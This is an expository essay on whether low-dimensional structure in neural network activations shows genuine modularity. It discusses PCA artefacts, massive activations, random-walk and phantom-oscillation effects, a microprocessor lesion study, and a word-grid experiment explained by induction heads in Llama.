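# Whether low-dimensional structure in neural network activations reflects genuine modularity

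## What low-dimensional and modular mean

A neural network processes each input as a series of long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers who collect many activations from one network often find that most of the variation among them lies along a few directions. Lee and Vijayan (2026) report a typical case in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*. When they gave six language models short word puzzles, 30 directions accounted for between 40 and 90 per cent of the variation in the activations, although each activation had roughly 5,000 coordinates.

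Some researchers read results like this as a sign that the network is modular, meaning that it consists of a few reusable parts, each with its own direction or small group of directions. If they are right, someone could inspect, repair or switch off one part of a language model without changing the rest. But the same pattern can arise in a system with no such parts. The input may have been repetitive, the task may have required only a few numbers, or the method of analysis may return a few directions for any data. Low-dimensional structure is therefore evidence of modularity only to the extent that an experiment can rule out these other explanations.

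### Activations and principal components

Strictly, an activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Most measurements on language models use the residual stream of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The residual stream is a running vector, one per token, that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write it as a sum:

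$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector for the token, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention step of layer $k$ adds after gathering information from other tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the feed-forward step adds after transforming each token's vector separately. Every layer adds to the same coordinates, so no coordinate belongs to a single layer.

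Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to count directions. It starts from a collection of activations with $d$ coordinates each, subtracts their average, and computes the covariance matrix. This is a $d \times d$ table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal; the other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of the matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of each one is the variance along it. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, these directions are the principal components. The explained variance of the first $k$ is their share of the total:

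$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

No other choice of $k$ directions gives a higher share. All the vectors one can build from those $k$ directions form a subspace, so Lee and Vijayan's finding means that a 30-dimensional subspace reproduces 40 to 90 per cent of the variance.

Several of their choices affect that number. Every prompt followed the same template of five solved examples (a country and its capital, say), each marked with "Q:" and "A:", followed by an unanswered question. They pooled the vectors of all tokens from all layers, so part of the variance comes from differences between early and late layers. They also scaled every vector to length one before the analysis.

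A percentage depends on where the analyst cuts the list of components. The participation ratio avoids the cut:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is $k$ if $k$ components share the variance equally and the others have none, so it is 1 if one component has all the variance. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed it for eight language models, dividing by the number of eigenvalues so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Two of the models, Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B, reached similar accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the ratio for Qwen-3B was much lower. They infer that the two models solve the tasks by different internal strategies, one more compact than the other, but a low ratio can also have a more mundane cause.

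### One very large coordinate

Data can look roughly one-dimensional even when 1,000 coordinates vary independently. If one coordinate has variance 10,000 and the other 999 each have variance 1, the first principal component points along the large coordinate and explains 10,000/10,999, or 90.9 per cent, of the variance. The participation ratio is $10{,}999^2 / (10{,}000^2 + 999)$, or 1.21. Yet explaining 95 per cent of the variance takes 451 components, and explaining 99 per cent takes 891. Without the large coordinate, the participation ratio of the rest is 999.

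The arithmetic is correct, but variance grows with the square of a coordinate's size, and a network doesn't have to use its coordinates in proportion to those squares.

Transformers do have a few coordinates like this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of about 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median value was about 0.2. These "massive activations" sat in two fixed coordinates, on the opening token and on the first full stop or line break. They hardly changed from one text to another, but they dominate the variance because they are present at some tokens and absent at others. For a rough calculation, suppose that one token in a hundred has the value 2,000 in some coordinate and the others have a value near zero. The variance of that coordinate is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 2{,}000^2$, or about 39,600. Some 4,000 ordinary coordinates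 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add only about 1,000 in total, so that single coordinate would account for about 97 per cent of the variance.

Measured values come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran PCA on the middle layers of several models, then repeated it without certain tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without the first and special tokens |
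|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

*Share of variance along the first principal component, from Delisle and Tan. Special tokens are markers, such as the one for the start of a text, that the software inserts.*

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, a single position per text accounts for nearly all of the apparent one-dimensionality. Leaving that position out changes little in Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-160M, presumably because other tokens also have very large values. Sun and colleagues found such values on punctuation and on words such as "and" or "of" in several models. The low ratios that Chakraborty and colleagues found for Qwen-3B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B may therefore reflect a few very large values rather than a compact way of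 representing a problem. This is less of a concern for Lee and Vijayan's results, because their scaling gives a very long vector no more weight than a short one.

The effect is well known. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), many of the plots omit the first token because its activation vector is so long that it would hide everything else. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the drop in dimension in the middle layers of transformers mainly to massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one channel in the input to a particular feed-forward step controls whether a token develops massive activations. These activations also inflate explained-variance scores. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (dictionaries that rebuild each activation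 from a few entries out of many) that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed a third of the variance outside the first component.

### Parts without negative weights

Principal components may have negative entries, and they may cancel each other when summed. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids this. It takes a table of non-negative data $X$, with one column per measurement, and approximates it as

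$$X \approx WH$$

where neither $W$ nor $H$ has a negative entry. Each column of $W$ is a pattern across the coordinates, and $H$ lists how much of each pattern goes into each measurement. Patterns can only add up, so they tend to look like parts. Students of movement use NMF to extract muscle synergies, fixed patterns of relative activation across several muscles that the nervous system may recruit as one unit.

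The patterns resemble parts partly because of the constraint. The analyst chooses the number of patterns beforehand, and the procedure returns that many whether or not the system has parts. Barez and colleagues note that the solution is unique only under extra assumptions, for example that each pattern appears almost alone in at least one measurement. Because neural activations also contain negative numbers, researchers either transform the data first, which may distort it, or use semi-NMF, a variant that allows negative values in the patterns in $W$ and requires only the amounts in $H$ to be non-negative.

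PCA favors perpendicular directions and ranks them by variance. But a network's useful features may overlap, or may matter only in certain contexts and so add little variance overall. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering (adding a direction to a network's activations to change its output).

### What makes something a module

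A module is a part of a system that performs one function and that an experimenter can disrupt without disrupting the others. Testing for modules therefore requires an intervention, and the basic one is ablation, which means removing a component or subspace from a running network to see what fails. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) takes its criterion from neuroscience, where the accepted standard is double dissociation. Removing part A harms function A and spares function B, and removing part B does the reverse. Half of this pattern is not enough, because if damage to one part of a language model ruins arithmetic but spares grammar, arithmetic may just be more fragile and suffer first from damage anywhere. Finding a different part whose removal ruins grammar but spares arithmetic rules out that explanation.

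The effect of removing a component also depends on what the experimenter puts in its place. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting four activations of ordinary size to zero did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their average values, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. The model depends on these activations as it would on any fixed constant in its equations, but they carry almost no information about the input.

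Ablation takes effort, so many studies instead measure selectivity, which is whether a neuron responds more strongly to one kind of input than to another. Selectivity is a poor substitute. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews experiments in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers one at a time. A neuron's selectivity for one class of image had little relation to how much accuracy the network lost without that neuron.

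Steering also falls short of double dissociation. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of several structures that represent refusal. Lee and Vijayan's intervention has a similar limit. They regressed the answer's position along each component on the positions of the question and the separator, and kept the three components with the best fit. Then they pushed the last token of a prompt further along those three components in five middle layers. Pythia-12B's answer changed every time, compared with 10 to 25 per cent of the time for an equally large push along the three worst-fitting components. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-3-27B and nearly absent on one task, at 9 against 6 per cent. The answers clearly depend on those directions in most of the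 models. The experiment measured no other outcome, so it is unknown whether other abilities depend on them too. A push that garbled every ability of the model would have given the same result.

### Neurons, subspaces and the number of dimensions

A module may be a set of neurons or a subspace of activation space. If the modules are sets of neurons, each function has its own set, and ablating that set harms only that function. Functions may also share every neuron but occupy separate directions, in which case the modules are subspaces.

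A network's modules can correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single neurons. Suppose one function uses a signal $a$, another uses an unrelated signal $b$, and two neurons take the values $a + b$ and $a - b$. Deleting either neuron damages both signals, so a researcher who tested single neurons would find no modules. But the sum of the two neurons is $2a$ and their difference is $2b$, so removing the direction $(1, 1)$ erases $a$ and leaves $b$ intact, and removing $(1, -1)$ does the reverse. Testing directions would therefore reveal two modules.

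On either definition, the number of dimensions does not determine whether modules exist. Suppose one signal drives every unit in a network, with a fixed strength for each unit. The activations lie on a single line and the participation ratio is exactly 1, but there are no modules, because removing that line removes all the activity. Now suppose a system consists of two independent circuits, each with 50 dimensions, and all 100 dimensions have equal variance. Its participation ratio is 100, and it is fully modular. PCA would not reveal the boundary between the circuits. Because the variances are equal, any set of perpendicular directions explains the data equally well, and the components the software returns will usually mix both circuits.

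Low dimensionality limits how many modules could exist as linearly independent subspaces, but it does not show that any exist. For example, activations confined to 30 dimensions can contain at most 30 such subspaces.

### Other sources of low dimension

Smoothness in time can make activity look low-dimensional, because a few slow curves reproduce most of a slowly drifting signal. Averaging over repetitions has a similar effect, since it discards whatever differed between them. The number of conditions also limits how many dimensions can appear. If an experimenter records thousands of neurons and averages each neuron's activity within each of 12 conditions, the 12 average patterns span at most 11 dimensions after centring, whatever the neurons do. Lee and Vijayan's template may have a milder effect of this kind, because the same markers recur in every example.

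The task itself may need few dimensions. Two numbers are enough to report the position of a dot on a screen, and a network trained only to do that gains little from using more. In animals and robots, the body and its surroundings also limit movement, since joints allow only some movements. The last source of low-dimensional structure is the method of analysis, through the biases already described for PCA and NMF.

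To separate these from modularity, researchers need a baseline, meaning the same analysis run on data or networks that lack the structure. A baseline helps only if it keeps the rival explanation in place. In Lee and Vijayan's regression, the best-fitting components had an average $R^2$ (the share of variance that a regression predicts) between 0.65 and 0.99, which fell to 0.02 or less after they shuffled the answers. This rules out chance, but not a component that only tracks a token's position in the prompt. Because the question, separator and answer are close together, such a component would also fit well, and shuffling would destroy that fit just as thoroughly. The control also applies only to the regression, so the 40 to 90 per cent still has no baseline.

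Delisle and Tan used a baseline that does rule out a rival explanation. They ran the same text through Pythia-160M and through three copies of it with random weights. The first component explained about 93 per cent of the variance at layers 3 to 5 of the trained model, but never much more than 5 per cent at any layer of the untrained copies. The dominant direction therefore comes from training, not from the text or the architecture alone. It is still not a module, because it mostly reflects the presence of massive activations.

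## A random walk and a microprocessor: systems whose structure is known

A decomposition method is easiest to judge on a system whose structure the analyst already knows. A random walk in thousands of dimensions has no parts, so any parts that PCA appears to find in it are artefacts. Engineers designed and labelled the parts of a microprocessor, so a method that detects modules ought to find them.

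### A random walk in 10,000 dimensions

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied PCA to the path of a point that moves at random. At each step the point moves by a random vector $\xi_t$, which has mean zero and is independent of all earlier steps:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

In the main simulation, a point took 1,000 steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Even so, the first principal component accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in its position, and the first 12 for about 95 per cent.

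The reason is easier to see by comparing steps instead of coordinates. The covariance matrix has one row per coordinate. A second matrix has one row per step and contains the inner product of the positions at steps $s$ and $t$, after the average position is subtracted from each. Both matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a scale factor, and the eigenvectors of the second show how the point moves along each component over time.

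Two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of two different steps is close to zero. Suppose each step has length one. The positions at steps 200 and 700 share only the first 200 steps, so their inner product is about 200. In general, the inner product of the positions at steps $s$ and $t$ is about the smaller of $s$ and $t$. It doesn't depend on which directions the point took, so every high-dimensional random walk has nearly the same table of inner products.

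After centring, the inverse of this table has a simple form. Applied to a series $u_1, \dots, u_n$, it gives $2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1}$ at every step except the two ends. An eigenvector is a series that this operation merely multiplies by a constant, and a cosine has that property:

$$2\cos(\theta t) - \cos(\theta(t-1)) - \cos(\theta(t+1)) = 2(1-\cos\theta)\cos(\theta t)$$

The ends of the walk allow only cosines that complete a whole number of half-cycles, so component $k$ has $\theta = \pi k/n$. The variance along it is the reciprocal of the factor above:

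$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The total variance is $(n^2-1)/6$, or nearly $n^2/6$. Component $k$ therefore holds a share of

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

which is 60.8 per cent for the first component, 15.2 for the second and 6.8 for the third. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein divide by the total before centring, which is about three times too large, and then rescale the shares so that they add up to one. The formula comes out the same.

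These shares give a participation ratio of exactly 2.5 for a very long walk. The ratio is low because the steps are added up. PCA on the 1,000 step vectors themselves would give a participation ratio of about 900.

Because each component is a cosine in time, plotting one against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions each oscillate at a fixed frequency. If $x = \cos(\pi t/n)$ and $y = \cos(2\pi t/n)$, then $y = 2x^2 - 1$, so the first two components of a random walk always trace a parabola. The path turns halfway through any recording, wherever the analyst starts and stops it, so the turn is not evidence that the system has finished one stage and begun another.

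The result holds for any distribution of steps with mean zero and finite covariance, provided that the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. A constant drift adds a leading component along the drift and leaves the others unchanged. A pull towards the origin changes the result more. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein let the point lose a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance from the origin at each step. The point behaves like a free random walk for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, and then its variance spreads over more components. This period is about 5,000 steps for $\alpha = 0.0001$ and about 5 steps for $\alpha = 0.1$. In recordings of 1,000 steps, $\alpha = 0.0001$ gave near-perfect Lissajous curves and $\alpha = 0.1$ gave unrecognisable ones. The artefact is therefore strongest when a system's state persists for longer than the recording lasts.

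Neural networks produce data of this kind. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over several stretches of its training. The variances of the components matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, which suggests a steady drift. Activations can behave similarly, because a token's path through the layers of a transformer is also a running sum. According to the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard*, if that path looks like a random walk, the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process the data. An AI agent's activations also change slowly over a long run.

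### Phantom oscillations

The random walk is one case of a wider effect that Shinn (2023) calls "phantom oscillations", in which principal components can oscillate even though the data do not. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, list noise, smoothness and small shifts between observations as possible causes.

Waves appear when noise accumulates, as in the random walk, or when a researcher smooths it, for instance to turn a neuron's separate spikes into a continuous firing rate. If the noise is independent from one moment to the next, the variance spreads almost evenly over the components, as in Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's model when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

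Smoothness alone is enough to produce wave-shaped principal components. In a smooth signal, neighbouring moments resemble each other. If the resemblance depends only on how far apart two moments are, shifting the whole recording in time leaves its statistics unchanged. Waves are the patterns that change only in phase under such a shift, so they become the principal components. Slow waves come first because a smooth signal contains little rapid change. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derived a similar result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid. The same happens in photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, warn that very different datasets can therefore yield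 similar components.

Small time shifts can split one signal into several components. The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* takes a population of neurons that all follow the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$. Their activity lies on a single line. Now suppose that the researchers recorded the neurons in different sessions, and that neuron $i$ responded slightly early or late, by a time $\tau_i$. Its activity is then

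$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t)$$

and the slope $z'(t)$ appears as a second component, although the neurons still carry only one signal. The next term of the expansion brings in the second derivative. A bell, its slope and the slope of its slope have one, two and three humps, which look like waves of rising frequency. If the bell has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and the shifts have one of 50, the second component has about a tenth of the variance of the first. *Demixed principal component analysis* found components of this shape in recordings from a memory task and judged them likely artefacts. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, six simulated neurons with random delays traced a horseshoe in the plane of their first two components, a warning for anyone who studies rotations in motor cortex.

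Kitouni and colleagues describe phantom oscillations as occurring at several frequencies at once, one per component, with the lower frequencies explaining more variance. A researcher can plot each component against time and check for this ordering. If the data drift slowly, the researcher can also repeat the analysis on half the recording. A real ten-second rhythm will still take ten seconds, but the waves of a random walk will be half as long.

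The usual checks for this artefact are weak. Splitting the data into halves doesn't expose it, because both halves are smooth and yield the same kind of waves. Shuffling the time points doesn't change the result, because PCA doesn't depend on their order. Shuffling each coordinate separately removes the smoothness, so any smooth dataset would pass the test. Random series that are as smooth as the data are a useful baseline.

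### Two studies of networks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem while studying how small transformers learn, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each prompt contained up to 16 input-output pairs. Each input was eight numbers, and its output was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The network had to predict each output from the earlier pairs. The weights in the sum came from a fixed set of $M$ possibilities. A network could memorise that set, or it could learn ridge regression, a general method that also works for weights outside the set. The researchers trained 24 networks with different values of $M$, saved each one about 2,200 times during training, and ran PCA on the combined predictions of all the saved versions.

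The first two components accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance. In their plane, networks with a small $M$ went straight to the memorised solution and those with a large $M$ went straight to ridge regression. Networks in between curved towards ridge regression and then turned away from it. A random walk also produces this kind of turn, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it need not mean anything. They accept it because it matches a separate measurement. The same networks' prediction error on problems with new weights fell and then rose, and was lowest at about the moment when the curve turned.

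That is good support, because the error on new problems doesn't depend on PCA. The contrast between networks also helps, because smoothness alone would not make the path bend more at some values of $M$ than at others. Other features of the curves are less certain. The curves looked quite different when Carroll and colleagues used only versions saved at equal intervals, because this gave less weight to early training, when networks change fastest.

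Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for successive neutron numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. Smooth data can produce such curves, so the researchers tested whether the network used these components. They projected its activations onto the first $k$ components and ran the rest of the network on the result. A fairly small number of components preserved most of its accuracy in predicting binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together.

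The test shows that the leading components contain most of what the network needs, but phantom components could also pass it. If the vectors change smoothly with the neutron number, a few slow waves can rebuild them almost completely, and the network would perform well on the rebuilt vectors however it was organised internally. Two other findings are stronger evidence. First, the vectors for even and odd proton numbers separated clearly. Even and odd numbers alternate at every step, which is as fast as a pattern can vary, so smoothness would have pushed this pattern into the last components instead of the first. Second, the researchers altered the helix. Stretching it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. The geometry therefore affects the output, although neither change shows that a separate part of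 the network depends on it.

### A chip with known parts

The microprocessor poses the opposite problem, because its modules certainly exist. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The chip's instruction decoder reads each command and switches other circuits on or off, its registers each hold one byte, and its arithmetic logic unit adds and subtracts. Another team had reconstructed the wiring from photographs of the silicon, and a simulator based on that reconstruction gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

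"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied NMF to 100,000 time steps of transistor activity. It used six components, the number that gave the most interpretable result, and compared each component's activity over time with 25 signals whose purpose was known. One component followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. Six components and 25 signals make 150 pairs, so a few good matches could arise by chance, but the chip does run on a two-phase clock, and these matches are probably real.

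The six NMF components provide little information about how the chip is built. The clock times circuits all over the chip, much as a single signal might drive every unit of a network, so its component reflects coordination between parts rather than any one part. Jonas and Kording report no component corresponding to the decoder, the registers or the arithmetic logic unit. They suggest that this is because starting a game exercises only some of what the chip can do, NMF adds patterns together whereas transistors interact nonlinearly, and the chip has parts within parts, which a flat list of six patterns cannot represent.

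They performed the lesions (the neuroscience term for ablations) by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

*Counts from Jonas and Kording. They add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.*

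The 186 transistors that stopped only one game carry out small operations, such as adding two bits. A game fails if it uses the damaged operation while starting up. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would together form a real double dissociation, even though the chip has no Donkey Kong module and the two games use different mixtures of the same circuits.

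A double dissociation therefore identifies modules only if the experimenter tests the functions the parts actually perform. Similarly, Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from their lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one calculation, throughout the experiment. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model face the same difficulty when they score it on broad tasks such as arithmetic or grammar, which may each involve many smaller operations.

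The other methods also gave a mix of true and misleading results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also averaged activity within regions of the chip and tested whether one region's past helped to predict another's future. This test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where the chip collects its results, but in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the other registers.

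Jonas and Kording raise the objection that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a much larger scale, and the brain evolved rather than being designed by a small team. Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small and deterministic, has one type of transistor, and allows any experiment the researcher likes. That answer is reasonable for noise and size but weaker for NMF, because a sum of patterns describes logic gates badly and may suit a transformer's residual stream better.

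Jonas and Kording also set a higher standard than is needed to show modularity. They wanted to understand how the chip computes, and they argue that locating a function is only a first step. They allow that removing something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. That result would be useful to someone who only wants to know whether modules exist, and the possibility suggests that single transistors were too small a unit to test.

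PCA and NMF can thus find components in a system without modules and fail to find the modules in a system that has them. Dyer and Kording illustrate both errors with three sets of points on a page: an oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. All three have the same principal components, so a researcher couldn't tell from the components alone which set they came from. The components fully describe the oval cloud, but they don't correspond to the separate clouds in the mixture or show that the dinosaur is a single continuous line.

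## The word grid in Llama's activations

Nobody knows in advance what parts a language model has, but an experimenter can choose the structure of the text it reads. In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", on a 4 by 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to the word directly above, below, left or right, and wrote down each word they reached. They gave this list, with no description of the grid, to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation. They measured the model's accuracy at each step as the total probability it assigned to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

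*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) repeated the experiment with walks of 1,400 words. Accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words, compared with about 0.19 if the probability were spread evenly over the 16 words. In both studies, the grid appeared when the averaged activations were plotted on their first two principal components. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had rearranged its representations of the words to match the grid, and that this allowed it to predict the next word. Arditi argues that the model only copies word pairs it has already seen, and that the grid is a by-product of this copying.

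### Averages and energy

Each point in the plot is an average of many activations. Park and colleagues took a given layer's activations for the last 50 tokens and averaged them by word. Because a stretch of 50 tokens can miss a word, they pooled 16 walks, each starting from a different word. The resulting 16 vectors span at most 15 dimensions after centring, and the researchers used PCA to choose two directions for the plot. At layer 26, words that were neighbours in the grid appeared side by side, and the grid was clearer in deeper layers than in early ones.

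The grid or ring doesn't always appear in the first two components. For words on a ring, Park and colleagues found it in the second and third components of a smaller Llama model. *Priors in Time* (2025) repeats the experiment on a 3 by 3 grid and plots either the first and second components or the second and third, whichever pair shows the graph better. Choosing between pairs makes a match easier to find. In another test, Park and colleagues put the seven days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two components showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the scrambled order, so the directions with the most variance did not match the task.

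To measure the match without a picture, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It would be zero if every word had the same vector, but it never reached zero. It was lowest shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the graph first and then uses it. The order of events would also fit a single cause that affects the geometry early and the predictions later.

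They also proved that the averages' principal components are the patterns that change most slowly from neighbour to neighbour, provided the averages minimise the energy without collapsing onto one point. Mathematicians often draw a graph using these patterns as coordinates, which is called a spectral embedding. For the grid, the measured components had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the predicted ones (1 would be a perfect match).

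Park and colleagues did consider copying. Their baseline is a model that predicts perfectly once it has met the current word before. With $n$ equally likely words and a context of length $l$, it succeeds with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

On a grid of 25 words, this baseline gives an accuracy of 91 per cent after 60 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which fits neither this baseline nor a version that needs two encounters. These results rule out a perfect copier, but not one that becomes reliable only after many repetitions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task, treats a similar reference point only as the moment when copying becomes possible.

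### Copying by induction

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already described the copying mechanism that Arditi proposes, which lets a transformer complete a repeated sequence. For example, if the text contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again, the transformer can predict "bird". Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them into the current token's residual stream. The circuit that completes the sequence, called an induction circuit, needs two kinds of head.

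1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds to the residual stream of "bird" the information that "apple" came before.
2. At the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer searches for tokens that carry this information, and finds "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" into the residual stream of the second "apple", which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

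Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so any word the circuit copies is a valid answer. Once "apple" has appeared many times, the circuit can spread the probability over all the words that followed it, without representing the grid's layout.

To find these heads, Arditi gave the model a random sequence of 32 tokens twice in a row. Previous-token heads attend one position back, and induction heads attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. He ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each behaviour, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero during the grid task.

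| Heads removed | Final accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

*Results from Arditi. A dash means that the post shows no plot for that condition.*

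Without the induction heads, the grid was still there but the model could no longer predict well, so the grid is not sufficient for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the predictions. No ablation in the post removes the grid and leaves accuracy intact, so these results are only half of a double dissociation, and the grid might still contribute to the predictions.

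### Neighbour mixing on a ring

In Arditi's explanation of the grid, previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each activation. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid. "Apple" follows "bird" in one place and "house" in another, so its average activation over many occurrences is roughly the vector for "apple" plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi tested this on 16 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. PCA of the raw vectors showed a shapeless cloud. After he added to each vector the mean of its neighbours on the grid, PCA showed the grid.

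A ring of 16 words makes the effect easy to calculate. Like the steps of the random walk, the 16 vectors are almost perpendicular, and their lengths are nearly equal. After centring, their variance is spread evenly over 15 dimensions, so the top two components hold 2/15, or 13 per cent. Mixing replaces each vector $e_i$ by

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}\right)$$

Now take a wave that completes $k$ cycles around the ring, with the value $\cos(2\pi k i/16)$ at word $i$. The mean of its values at the two neighbouring words is the value at word $i$ times $\cos(2\pi k/16)$. Mixing therefore multiplies the whole wave by $1+\cos(2\pi k/16)$, and its variance by the square of that factor:

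$$\lambda_k = \left(1+\cos\frac{2\pi k}{16}\right)^2$$

Centring removes the constant pattern, $k=0$. The other 15 eigenvalues add up to 20. The largest, 3.70, occurs twice, for the cosine and sine that go around the ring once. Together these two components account for 37 per cent of the variance (7.40/20), and plotting one against the other puts the 16 words on a circle in the right order. Both components are slow waves like those that PCA finds in smooth time series, with position on the ring in place of time. The fastest pattern, which alternates from word to word, disappears. The participation ratio falls from 15 to 7.4.

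The same step lowers the Dirichlet energy. If the original vectors have length one, every pair of words starts at a squared distance of 2. Mixing reduces this to 1 for neighbours and raises it to 3 for words three or more steps apart. On the ring, the two leading components also match the spectral embedding exactly. So neither the fall in energy nor the match with the theorem shows whether a model has inferred the graph or its heads merely add in the preceding word.

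Park and colleagues used random pairs of neighbours in their ring experiment instead of a walk, so only the second word of each pair reliably follows a neighbour. Halving the mixing in the calculation gives the top two components a 27 per cent share, which is less than with full mixing but still twice the share before mixing.

Some direct evidence of mixing in Llama comes from Arditi, who plotted 200 activations individually instead of averaging them. Activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and those for "math" after "egg" tended to lie between the averages for "egg" and "math". The apparent single location for each word is a set of separate clusters, one for each preceding word.

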